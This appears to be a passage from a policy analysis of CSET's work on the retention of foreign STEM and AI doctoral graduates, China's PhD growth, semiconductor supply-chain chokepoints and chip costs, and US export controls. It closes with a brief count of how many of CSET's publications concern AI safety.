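The result depends on whom the analyst puts in the group and how long ago they graduated. Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022), in *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*, estimated how many foreign citizens with American doctorates in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) were still in the country in February 2017. Four of their sixteen graduating classes show how much the answer can vary:

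| Graduating class | Years since graduation | Stayed | Left | Stay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 16 to 17 | 6,575 | 1,799 | 79% |
| 2003 | 13 to 14 | 5,076 | 2,752 | 65% |
| 2010 | 6 to 7 | 8,844 | 3,310 | 73% |
| 2014 | 2 to 3 | 12,143 | 2,024 | 86% |

The stay rate an analyst reports depends on the class chosen. It is 86 percent for the class of 2014, 65 percent for the class of 2003, and 78 percent for the two combined. The class of 2000 had had longer to leave than the class of 2003 but had lost a smaller share of its members, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. Corrigan and his co-authors found that graduates left at higher rates after the dot-com crash and again after the recession of the late 2000s.

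The combined stay rate also depends on the size of each class. Suppose 90 percent of the foreign graduates in every class are still in the country after one year, and 70 percent after ten. If 1,000 people graduated ten years ago and another 1,000 graduated last year, 1,600 of the 2,000 remain, or 80 percent. If last year's class had 3,000 people instead, 3,400 of 4,000 remain, or 85 percent. The combined rate is five points higher, although the rate for each class is the same. American universities awarded far more STEM doctorates to foreigners in 2014 than in 2000, so a rate that combines all the classes gives more weight to recent graduates.

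### Who stays

CSET published stay rates for AI in December 2019, in *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, by Remco Zwetsloot, James Dunham, Zachary Arnold and Tina Huang. They used several surveys, 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals, and the career histories of about 2,000 recent AI doctoral graduates from American universities.

AI researchers graduate from many departments, so a list of computer science doctorates would have missed many of them. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) uses CSET's career data and describes how the center found its graduates. CSET took the twenty top-ranked universities for AI and searched the full text of dissertations for phrases such as "random forest", a machine learning method. It then removed dissertations that used the phrases in another sense. More than 40 percent of the graduates in Fry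 and Glennon's sample came from engineering departments.

Zwetsloot and his co-authors found that about 90 percent of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States after their degree and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. The rate was above 90 percent for students from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and about 75 percent for Europeans. Fewer than one in five of those who left went to China. They found no recent fall in retention, contrary to a common belief at the time.

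The five-year figure may be based on few people. The people in Fry and Glennon's sample graduated between 2014 and 2018, and if the 2019 study covered the same years, only its earliest class could have been five years past graduation. The study's stay rates also left out master's students, the largest group. CSET estimated that American universities awarded AI-related degrees to 44,000 foreign master's students a year, compared with 3,000 foreign doctoral students. No government survey tracked where the master's graduates went.

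The 2022 study covered all of STEM and a much longer period. Corrigan and his co-authors used the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) had sent to 124,580 people in 2017. They estimated that 77 percent of the 178,000 foreigners who earned STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States. The rate was 90 percent for Chinese citizens, 87 percent for Indians and 66 percent for everyone else. It was 76 percent for graduates in computer science and mathematics, the fields closest to AI, and 55 percent for those outside STEM.

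CSET had access to a 2019 survey but did not rely on it, because the NSF had warned that graduates living abroad were less likely to answer. This difference in response rates inflates the stay rate, the share of graduates who remain in the country. Suppose 75 of 100 graduates stay, and 80 percent of those who stay answer the survey but only 40 percent of those who leave. The respondents are then 60 graduates who stayed and 10 who left, so the stay rate appears to be 86 percent. Statisticians can correct for some of this, but the correction is least reliable for small groups, such as graduates from one country.

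Corrigan and colleagues concluded that fears of a "reverse brain drain" to China were largely unfounded, at least among people with STEM doctorates. The totals support this, since about 50,000 of 55,000 Chinese graduates had stayed in the United States, but the average of 90 percent hides a lower rate among some later graduates, shown in the paper's appendix. Of the Chinese citizens who graduated in 2000 and 2001, 96 percent were still in the country 15 years or more later, and about 200 had left. Of those who graduated in 2012 and 2013, only 86 percent remained after three to five years, and 1,083 had left. These are survey estimates for small groups, and the rate was back up to 94 percent for 2014 and 2015 graduates, though they had had little time to leave. Still, the figures are what one would expect if China had begun to attract more of its graduates home.

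### Doctorates in China and the 2025 projection

A stay rate covers only people who came to the United States. CSET also compared how many scientists each country trains. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021) projected that Chinese universities would award 77,179 STEM doctorates in 2025 and American universities 39,959. If the American figure included only U.S. citizens and permanent residents, China's would be more than three times as large.

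China's education ministry publishes the number of students who begin doctorates each year. In recent years, there had been about 93 STEM graduates for every 100 students who had entered six years earlier. Applying that ratio to the 83,134 students who entered in 2019 gives about 77,000 graduates in 2025. The American government publishes no equivalent count of entrants, so CSET took the number of US graduates in 2019 and assumed that it would grow by 2.85 percent a year, the recent growth rate of new enrollments.

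China's lead depends heavily on which subjects count:

| Fields counted | United States, 2025 | China, 2025 | China's total as a multiple of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM with health sciences | 39,959 | 77,179 | 1.9 |
| STEM without health sciences | 35,622 | 59,053 | 1.7 |
| Science and engineering, including social sciences | 49,538 | 61,326 | 1.2 |

The headline used the widest gap. Chinese statistics on medicine include some practicing doctors and students of traditional Chinese medicine, whom few people would count as competitors in AI. The paper notes this and includes the other versions, but its title does not show that the United States was still ahead in 2019 under the third definition.

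They also argued that much of the growth came from good universities. Institutions run by the central government, which are better on average than local ones, accounted for about 65 percent of the rise in new doctoral students between 2015 and 2019. However, these institutions were already producing about 80 percent of China's doctoral graduates, which suggests that local universities were expanding faster. The average quality of a Chinese doctorate could therefore have fallen even as the number of good ones rose.

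The forecast can be partly checked against figures for 2022. CSET projected 55,396 STEM doctorates in China that year and 36,728 in the United States. *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025), a report from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, gives 50,970 and 33,820. Both figures are 8 percent below CSET's projections, so the ratio between the countries was almost exactly as predicted, at 1.5 to 1. ITIF may have defined STEM differently, which could explain the shortfall.

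The 2022 figures test only the easier part of the forecast, because CSET's method assumes that 2022 graduates entered in 2016, before the steepest rise in Chinese enrollment. The 2025 projection depends on whether the much larger class of 2019 finished at the usual rate despite the pandemic and the strain of teaching more students. China had 612,500 doctoral students in all subjects in 2023, 10 percent more than a year earlier, according to Times Higher Education's *China’s PhD expansion ‘delays’ graduate employment challenges*. That is consistent with continued growth, but enrollment also rises when students take longer to finish. In the United States, growth in science and engineering graduate enrollment slowed in 2024, according to *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026), from the NSF's statistics center, NCSES.

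If both countries fell short by 8 percent again in 2025, China awarded about 71,000 STEM doctorates, still almost twice the American total of about 37,000. Confirming this would require official 2025 counts that use CSET's definitions.

### Where AI researchers work now

The best recent evidence on retention comes from outside CSET. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere.

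This measure differs slightly from CSET's stay rate because it starts at a conference rather than at graduation, and some of the 100 were already established. With so small a sample, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. The result still agrees with the 2019 study, although relations between the two countries had become much worse in between.

The flow of new arrivals looks weaker. American institutions employed or were training 59 percent of the researchers in the 2019 sample, and Chinese institutions 11 percent. In a similar sample from NeurIPS 2022, the American share was 42 percent and the Chinese share 28 percent. Nearly half of the researchers in the later sample came from China originally, and more of them were choosing to stay there. In 2019, Toner predicted that China would gradually keep more of its best people but would not attract many foreigners. A stay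 rate does not measure changes in the number of arrivals. If half as many Chinese students came to the United States and the same proportion stayed, the rate would be the same, but American laboratories would have half as many new Chinese researchers.

Fry and Glennon, who revised their paper in March 2026, studied what happens between students' arrival and their employment. Of the 1,757 graduates they drew from CSET's data, 522 had earned their first degrees in lower- and middle-income Asian countries, nearly all of them in China or India. Half of this group took a first job at a leading technology or AI employer, compared with about a quarter of those who had been undergraduates in the United States. Students commonly reached these employers through internships, which professors with ties to industry often helped them get. Barring foreign students from internships could therefore reduce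 the supply of researchers to American companies even if the number of student visas stayed the same.

After graduation, many foreigners work for up to three years under Optional Practical Training, an extension of the student visa. Most then need an H-1B visa, which is for specialty occupations. Congress caps these at 85,000 a year for companies, which enter a lottery when applications exceed the cap. Universities are exempt. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The immigration service said the next month that the fee did not apply to people changing status from inside the United States, so it affected researchers hired from abroad more than new graduates of American universities. Neither of these studies could measure the fee's effect, because the people in them had arrived years earlier.

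### What the counts leave out

Stay rates give every graduate equal weight. The ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China included Yang Zhilin, who studied at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, in 2023. Another founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. A ten percent loss is small, but these ten may have mattered more to China's AI sector than a hundred average graduates would have.

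People with doctorates are also only part of the workforce. Zwetsloot (2021) counted 1,886,000 bachelor's degrees in STEM in China in 2019 and 445,000 in the United States, a much wider gap than for doctorates. Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that three-quarters of foreign doctoral graduates in all subjects remain in America long term, compared with half of master's graduates and fewer than one in five of those with bachelor's degrees. CSET's rates of 80 or 90 percent therefore describe the graduates most likely to stay. In *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*, Zwetsloot proposed adding master's students to the NSF's surveys, along with questions about graduates' plans.

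People can also move late in their careers. If a scientist stays for 20 years and then takes a professorship in Beijing, any study that ends before the move will count them as having stayed. Departures are not always final either. In CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, a survey of AI doctoral graduates, those working outside the United States thought they were quite likely to move to another country. Data from a single date can't show whether someone who has left will return, or whether someone now in the United States has previously left and come back.

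Online profiles also have gaps, and CSET's career data cover only people whose education and jobs are public. A researcher who returned to China may keep a profile only on a Chinese site, and one who joined a military laboratory may have none. Such people would be more likely to be missing from the sample than a professor in California, which would make the stay rate look too high. Fry and Glennon also had to infer who was an immigrant from where each person earned a first degree. This method correctly identified 81 percent of the immigrants who replied to their survey.

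Work inside closed companies is also hard to measure. A profile may show that someone works at OpenAI or DeepSeek, but not whether they train the main models or maintain the payroll software. Samples drawn from conference papers omit anyone whose employer keeps its research secret, and CSET's publication counts omit the same people's work.

### Immigration reform and the fear of technology transfer

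CSET's recommendations follow from the finding that most foreign graduates want to stay. In *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, Zwetsloot and his co-authors argued that the immigration system was the weak point, since an Indian graduate with an AI doctorate could expect to wait about 50 years for permanent residence. They proposed:

- writing Optional Practical Training into law, so that a court or a new administration could not easily end it
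- creating a direct route from study to work, and a visa for people who want to start companies
- lifting the numerical limits on permanent residence for graduates in demand

The case for an entrepreneur's visa had the most direct evidence. Among graduates who entered the private sector, more than 40 percent of Americans but fewer than 20 percent of foreigners worked at small companies, which often can't afford to sponsor a visa or wait for one to be approved.

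Most of these proposals needed approval from Congress, where Toner had expected immigration reform to stall. In February 2022 the House of Representatives voted to exempt people with STEM doctorates from the per-country limits on permanent residence, but the measure did not become law. Others have since proposed smaller changes. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) called for a special H-1B category for foreign AI researchers.

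The main security objection to open immigration is technology transfer. A foreign student may learn something of military value at an American university and take it home, or pass it on without leaving the United States. Some American policymakers wanted fewer visas for Chinese STEM students because they believed too many returned to China to work on projects that harmed American security.

High stay rates are a partial answer to this objection. If nine in ten Chinese graduates remain, then under a ban on Chinese students the United States would lose nine researchers for each one it stopped from taking an American doctorate home. The person turned away could still study in China or Canada and read the same papers. But more than 5,000 of the Chinese graduates in the 2022 study had left, and a few of them in weapons laboratories would be enough to do serious damage. Stay rates also don't measure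 whether someone who remains in America is working for a Chinese institution as well.

CSET's researchers differed on how much weight to give the danger of harmful transfer. Toner expected broad restrictions to backfire. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) treated transfer as a more serious policy threat, but favored targeted measures over broad restrictions. The December 2019 study of AI graduates gave examples of such measures, including closer work with allies and a law requiring disclosure of foreign talent recruitment. Like Hannas, it called for more open-source intelligence, in this case on how transfer happens.

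Corrigan most strongly rejected the idea of a mass return to China, but told Axios (*International STEM graduates stick around the US*, 2022) that research security was still a concern and that the government should be "wary of specific ties". Two months earlier, the Justice Department had ended its China Initiative, which prosecuted researchers among others, after accusations of racial profiling. Many of its cases against Chinese researchers had collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of Chinese university researchers in America felt the government had profiled them.

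Targeted rules might avoid that drawback, but officials would need information that CSET's talent data mostly lack. To judge a researcher's tie to a foreign partner, an official has to know what the researcher is working on, who pays for the work and what the partner intends to do with the results. Procurement notices and Chinese university websites can supply some of these details, one institution at a time.

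## How CSET studies chip supply chains

A government can control the chips that run AI more easily than the ideas behind it, because chips are physical goods and only a few companies can make the best ones. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann drew on this difference in CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, to argue that general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for export controls, leaving hardware as the remaining target.

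An AI chip does very large numbers of identical calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor works mostly in sequence. AI chips also calculate with less precise numbers, which takes fewer transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing). The most common AI chip for developing AI is the graphics processing unit, or GPU.

### From design to packaging

Making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and 70 border crossings. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) groups the steps into design, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging.

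Designers decide what a chip should do, draw up its circuits, and then turn them into a physical layout of transistors and wires. A modern chip has billions of transistors, so designers need software called electronic design automation. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core intellectual property, from other companies.

Fabrication takes place in a factory called a fab. A furnace forms a cylinder of silicon, and machines slice it into thin discs called wafers. The fab then builds dozens of chips on each wafer, layer by layer. A typical layer goes like this:

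1. A deposition tool adds a thin film of material.
2. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.
3. A photolithography machine shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern. The photoresist dissolves where the light hits it.
4. An etching tool carves the exposed pattern into the film below, and the fab cleans off the remaining photoresist.
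5. A polishing tool flattens the surface for the next layer.

In the last stage, workers cut the wafer into chips, wire each one to a frame, seal it in a protective case and test it. This stage needs the most labor and is the easiest for a new company to enter.

Some companies, such as Intel, do all of this themselves. Others, such as Nvidia, only design and sell chips. They pay a foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC, to fabricate them.

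### How an analyst finds a chokepoint

Khan and his co-authors listed the inputs to each stage, estimated each input's share of the industry's value, and divided that value among countries by where companies had their headquarters. The figures are for 2019.

| Segment | Share of industry value | American firms | Chinese firms | Largest share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | under 1% | Japan, 3% |
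| Core intellectual property | 0.9% | 52% | 2% | Europe, 43% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 4% | Japan, 56% |
| Fabrication tools | 14.9% | 44% | 1% | Japan, 29% |
| Packaging and testing tools | 2.4% | 23% | 9% | Japan, 44% |
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 5% | South Korea, 19% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 7% | South Korea, 22% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 14% | Taiwan, 29% |
| Whole industry | 100% | 39% | 6% | South Korea, 16% |

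A country's total is the sum of its shares of each segment, weighted by the segment's value. Chinese companies had 7 percent of fabrication, which made up 38.4 percent of the industry's value, so fabrication added 2.7 points to China's total. Design added 1.5 points and packaging 1.3. Everything else, including all the tools, added about half a point.

The three largest service segments make up 78 percent of the value, and their country shares are partly guesswork. Companies that both design and make chips don't report the two activities separately, so Khan and colleagues looked at companies that only design chips. Those companies spent $59.5 billion on fabrication, or 56 percent of their $106.6 billion in sales, and Khan and colleagues assumed the same proportion for companies that do both. Memory chips repeat a simple circuit billions of times and should need less design work, so the proportion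 is probably too low for companies that make them.

Market value is also a poor guide to chokepoints. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which draw the finest circuits, had sales of $3.1 billion in 2019, or 0.7 percent of a $444.5 billion industry. But one Dutch company, ASML, made all of the machines, and nobody could mass-produce the most advanced chips without them.

Khan and colleagues therefore used a separate test, calling an input a chokepoint for China if advanced chips required it, only the United States and its allies produced it, and Chinese companies had little or no ability to make it. They considered a chokepoint stronger if the item was expensive, hard to steal or copy, and dependent on know-how that engineers learn only by experience, and if high costs kept the number of suppliers small.

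The test rules out some monopolies. American companies made all the machines that mark wafers with identifying codes, but the market was worth only $500,000 a year and other countries could easily have developed their own. An EUV machine, by contrast, has 100,000 parts and two kilometers of hoses. China's main lithography company, SMEE, had said it would introduce a less advanced lithography machine, an argon fluoride immersion scanner, by 2021 or 2022. Khan and colleagues warned that turning a prototype into a machine fit for mass production could take years.

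CSET's researchers used their own judgment to rate American and Chinese capabilities in each segment, on a scale from high to minimal or none, rather than estimate a replacement time for every input. This required enough engineering knowledge to recognize unlikely claims. When Chinese state media reported that a research institute had drawn 22-nanometer features with an older kind of light source, the researchers rejected the report as inconsistent with what such light can do.

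Engineers name each generation of chips, or node, by a length in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. According to the lithography chapter, EUV machines are necessary for mass production at 5 nm, but immersion scanners can produce chips down to 7 nm, a distinction that became important later. Banning only EUV machines would therefore still let China make quite advanced chips with immersion scanners it had already bought. Dutch and Japanese companies supplied these machines, so the United States needed its allies' help to close this gap.

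### What an older chip costs to make and run

If older chips could do the same work for a little more money, denying China the newest ones would achieve little, so Khan and Mann modeled the cost of a chip at each node. The news site TechSpot reported the main results in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*.

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
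| Factory cost for each wafer of yearly capacity | $11,220 | $13,169 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
| Capital used up per wafer in 2020 | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| TSMC's price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| TSMC's price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

Khan and Mann used a few numbers from TSMC's accounts to calculate that the company's capital lost 25.29 percent of its value each year and that this loss equaled 24.93 percent of revenue. At 5 nm, 25.29 percent of the $16,746 in capital per wafer is $4,235. Treating that as 24.93 percent of the price gives a price of $16,988 per wafer. A wafer holds about 71.4 chips of the size they chose, so each chip costs $238.

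Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020) explains that the last row compares chips with the same number of transistors. At 5 nm, 90.7 billion transistors fit on a chip of 610 square millimeters. At 16 nm, they would take up almost six times as much silicon, so a wafer would provide only about 12 such chips. A 16 nm wafer costs less than a quarter as much as a 5 nm wafer, but the same computing power costs more. Design adds $108 to each 5 nm chip, and packaging and testing add $80, for a total of $426.

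The 5 nm chip costs only 28 percent less to manufacture than its 16 nm equivalent, and slightly more than the 7 nm one. New chips save more on electricity, because smaller transistors use less power. *Why AI Chips Matter*, CSET's short version of the report, states that state-of-the-art chips are at least ten times as cost-effective as older ones over a three-year life. "State-of-the-art" here means 16 nm or smaller, so the tenfold figure does not describe the difference between a 7 nm chip and a 5 nm one.

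CSET estimates that a chip designed for AI is 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as an ordinary processor. Combined with the tenfold gain from newer manufacturing, the total gain is 100 to 10,000 times. CSET put the cost of training a leading system at up to $100 million, so the same job on older AI chips would have cost at least $1 billion. It also equated a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of progress in ordinary processors. According to Leiphone, that figure is based on efficiency having doubled every 2.6 years, and a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings.

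### How well the cost model holds up

Scotten Jones, whose company sells cost models to chipmakers, found several faults in CSET's cost model. In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, Jones (2020) pointed out that TSMC writes off equipment evenly over five years and buildings over ten. Even a new 5 nm factory therefore loses less than 20 percent of its value a year, and a 90 nm factory was already fully written off. Khan and Mann had also assumed the same profit margin at every node, although margins are lower on new processes. Jones concluded that CSET's prices were too low for old nodes and too high for new ones, but not by a factor of ten.

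These corrections strengthen CSET's argument. With a 20 percent depreciation rate for both nodes and nothing else changed, the price of the 5 nm chip falls to about $188 and that of the 7 nm chip rises to about $285. The newest chip is then clearly cheaper to make as well as cheaper to run. Jones had a commercial reason to criticize a free alternative, but the point about depreciation is easy to check against TSMC's disclosures.

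A more serious weakness is that CSET compared production costs, while most buyers pay Nvidia's prices. The research organization Epoch AI puts the price of an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, at $34,000. Running an H100 at its maximum of 700 watts for three years, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, takes about $1,840 of electricity, or 5 percent of the purchase price. Ten times as much electricity would still cost less than the chip. A Chinese company that sold older chips at close to cost could therefore compete with Nvidia for some work, although its customers would also need more buildings, cooling and cables.

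Design can also make up for part of the gap in manufacturing. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, models how much faster an AI chip becomes when its maker moves from 12 nm to 3 nm. Some of the running time goes on moving data to and from memory, which newer transistors don't speed up. For a typical language model, that part is 26 percent. Another 64 percent is calculation, which becomes 14.5 times as fast. The last 10 percent is waiting time of other kinds, which improves about 2.6 times under one of the article's assumptions. The new running time, as a fraction of the old, is:

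0.26 + (0.64 ÷ 14.5) + (0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 0.34

The chip is therefore only 2.9 times as fast, whereas three generations of progress would traditionally have made it eight times as fast. In simulations, a specialized 12 nm design beat Nvidia's 7 nm and 5 nm chips. Nobody had manufactured that design, and an American company could regain the lead by using the same ideas at 3 nm. But a factor of three is a much smaller handicap than CSET implied when it called work at the frontier without state-of-the-art chips "virtually impossible."

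### How much came from the data team

Khan, the former technology lawyer, and his co-authors based the 2021 study mainly on financial statements and on figures from industry associations and market research firms such as IC Insights and VLSI Research. They cited an explanatory series on Samsung's website and lecture notes from the New Jersey Institute of Technology for the basic steps of fabrication.

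None of this work required the merged corpus, a classifier or software to match company names. The value estimates are arithmetic that would fit in a spreadsheet. Murdick, then head of data science, is one of eight people thanked in the acknowledgments for discussions and comments. A think tank with no data scientists could have written both reports if it had access to the market figures and someone with Khan's patience for technical detail. Knowledge of China mattered more than programming because much of the 2021 study assesses individual Chinese suppliers.

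CSET's data and software staff had a larger part in the later Supply Chain Explorer, a free online tool from ETO that presents the chip supply chain as a diagram. A user can select a step, such as lithography, and see what it requires and which countries and companies provide it. The tool makes a long report much easier to consult, but it makes old figures look current. A market share from 2019, for example, is of little use for judging a Chinese toolmaker that has grown quickly since.

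### From CSET's papers to the export controls

Khan's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* recommended a policy in December 2019, more than a year before CSET published its full supply chain study. Carrick Flynn, another CSET researcher, published recommendations on export controls for AI in February 2020. CSET predicted in *Why AI Chips Matter* that coordinated limits by the United States and its allies could delay Chinese production of state-of-the-art AI chips by ten years or more.

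On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department announced controls on chip exports to China. The rules require licenses for certain advanced chips and for certain equipment Chinese factories would need to make them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*. Japan and the Netherlands also restricted equipment exports in 2023.

The best evidence of CSET's influence is the careers of its staff. Khan and Buchanan had both moved from CSET to the White House before the rules came out, and Buchanan helped design them. CSET lists Tarun Chhabra as one of five people who wrote a February 2020 report on cooperation with allies. He became the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security in 2021.

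The evidence that the papers themselves influenced the controls is weaker. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) cites the 2021 supply chain study and a later CSET report on chip manufacturing. This shows that government advisers used CSET's work, but the citation came two years after the controls. A draft rule or internal memo that relied on CSET's list of chokepoints would be much better evidence.

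The rules also resemble CSET's proposals in singling out advanced chips and the machines that make them. But officials had reached similar ideas on their own. The Trump administration was already pressing the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China before *AI Chips* came out, and it restricted Huawei's access to foreign foundries in May 2020. CSET probably gave the government details, arguments and trained people for a policy that some officials already favored.

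The 2022 rules restricted sales of both chips and chipmaking machines to China, which in one respect went against CSET's earlier reasoning. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which Khan and Flynn published with the Brookings Institution in April 2020, argued, in CSET's summary, that it was in the interest of democracies for China to "remain reliant on them" for the best chips. China can depend on foreign chips only if it can buy some, so the policy that best fits this goal is to withhold the machines but keep selling most of the chips. Chinese factories would then fall behind while Chinese customers stayed with American suppliers.

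### The case that the controls slowed China

The strongest evidence for the controls concerns how much computing power China has. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the United States had five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China. It also said that Chinese technology companies repeatedly named a chip shortage as their greatest obstacle. Companies have little reason to invent such a weakness, although they may also complain about shortages to seek subsidies.

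Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, can design good chips but cannot make enough of them. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the controls on manufacturing equipment. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027.

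These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the export controls, because the United States was ahead before 2022 and American companies have since spent far more on data centers. Part of a fivefold lead would exist without any controls. The causal link is clearest for the controls on equipment, because a factory without the right scanner can't produce the chip however much money its owner has.

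The gap in speed between the best individual Western and Chinese chips has narrowed. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* puts it at about tenfold in 2018 and threefold when Nvidia's B200 was competing with Huawei's Ascend 910C. The BR100, designed by the Chinese company Biren and made by TSMC, was allegedly the fastest chip on the market when it came out. It was evidence of Chinese skill in design and of continuing dependence on foreign fabrication.

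Taken literally, CSET's forecast of a decade's delay has held up badly. In 2020 CSET noted that a Chinese company had recently gained a small amount of state-of-the-art capacity. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor, well below CSET's limit of 16 nm, made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC had bought many immersion scanners before the allies imposed the concerted limits that the forecast assumed, so this was not a fair test of the policy CSET proposed. The processor does confirm the lithography chapter's warning that those scanners could be used to make 7 nm chips.

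### The case that they hastened self-sufficiency

Before the controls, a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy a slower domestic chip when Nvidia would sell it a better one. A ban forces the company to buy domestic chips, so its orders pay for the next generation of them and its engineers find the faults in Chinese software. This objection is the most awkward one for CSET because it follows directly from Khan and Flynn's argument about dependence.

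China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before the controls, however. In 2014 its government began a plan to give the chip industry $150 billion over ten years, according to Khan and colleagues. Adamson and colleagues add that the Chinese government would probably create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the US government did, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. If so, American sales would do little to hold back Huawei. The controls may still have sped up the move to Chinese chips among private buyers, who had been much less interested in self-sufficiency than the government.

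An analyst who counted only Huawei's output would underestimate the computing power available to Chinese developers. Chinese companies bought chips and equipment before restrictions took effect, and smugglers have brought in Nvidia chips since. The Congressional Research Service also noted that no controls prevented Chinese companies from training AI through cloud providers, inside or outside China.

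Efficient models make it harder to judge how well export controls work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, although it had reported using only about 2,000 Nvidia chips for the main training run. These were H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export rules and which the US government stopped it from selling to China in 2023. The chips were American, and a competitor with more chips can also use methods that save computing power, so the release didn't prove, as some people thought it did, that controls don't matter. Scarcity may have encouraged DeepSeek to economize, which would be a drawback of the controls even if the US kept its lead.

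### Selling chips again

American policy changed before the dispute was settled. In August 2025 President Trump said a deal was possible on a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off its performance. By then, IFP reported, the government had approved limited sales of the less powerful H20. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, released in 2024, to approved Chinese customers. According to IFP, the H200's processing performance is almost ten times the limit in the export rules.

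Controls that cover only a chip's processing power miss part of what makes it useful. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, but its larger and better memory makes it superior for running AI models. Khan and Mann had already listed faster access to memory among the design features that distinguish AI chips from other chips.

CFR calculated that three million H200s, if exported in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Supporters of the sales could answer that this is the kind of dependence Khan and Flynn had recommended. But chips keep working after they are sold, so by the time the seller refused another order, a Chinese laboratory could already have trained several generations of models on the chips it has.

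The harm from selling chips to China also depends on how scarce chips are. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), wrote in May that chip production would probably limit the growth of AI computing capacity for at least another year. During such a shortage, each chip sold to China is one an American company can't buy, so the sales raise prices and slow American AI development. CNAS applied this argument even to older chips. The argument would be much weaker if supply caught up with demand.

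## CSET's work on AI accidents, safety and frontier systems

Chip controls affect who can build advanced AI, but the country that builds it first can still have an accident or lose control of it. Open Philanthropy cited accidents as one of its main reasons for funding CSET. The center has written about accidents, but much less often than about chips, talent or China.

### How much of the output concerns safety

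In early October 2026, the first five pages of *Reports*, the list of publications on CSET's website, had 50 items and went back about eleven months. Half were translations, and the rest were mostly CSET's own reports and data briefs. This rough count excludes blog posts, which have a separate page.

A sample of 30 items from 2020 gives an early comparison. Ten are from April and May, ten from August and early September, and ten from September and October. The last ten come from CSET's *Publications*, an older version of the list. Nine of the ten from August and early September were translations, mostly of Chinese government budgets, the material CSET favored that summer.

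The table applies two tests to each item. An item meets the narrow test if it deals substantially with AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, escape human control or cause a catastrophe. The broad test also includes any item mainly about harm from AI, or about rules and practices meant to make AI safe.

| Publications | Items | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 sample | 30 | 0 | 0 |
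| November 2025 to early October 2026 | 50 | 3 (6%) | 10 (20%) |
| of these, CSET's own work | 25 | 2 (8%) | 5 (20%) |
| of these, translations | 25 | 1 (4%) | 5 (20%) |

The three items that pass the narrow test are a report on estimating catastrophic risk, a report on AI that does AI research, and a Chinese translation of a CSET blog post on misbehaving AI agents. The broad test adds a study of AI incidents, an analysis of proposals for governing frontier AI, and a guide to safety practices for organizations that adopt AI. It also adds four translations or summaries of Chinese rules, such as a national standard for generative AI services. Another reader might leave out the guide or one of the Chinese rules, and each omission would lower the broad share by two points.

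Chance could explain the rise under the narrow test. If the three items were spread at random among all 80, all three would land in the later group about one time in four. For the ten items under the broader test, the chance is under 1 percent, so that increase is probably real. The 2020 figure doesn't show that CSET ignored safety that year. Finding none in a random sample of 30 would be compatible with a true share of nearly 10 percent, and these 30 were three blocks of consecutive items rather than a random sample.

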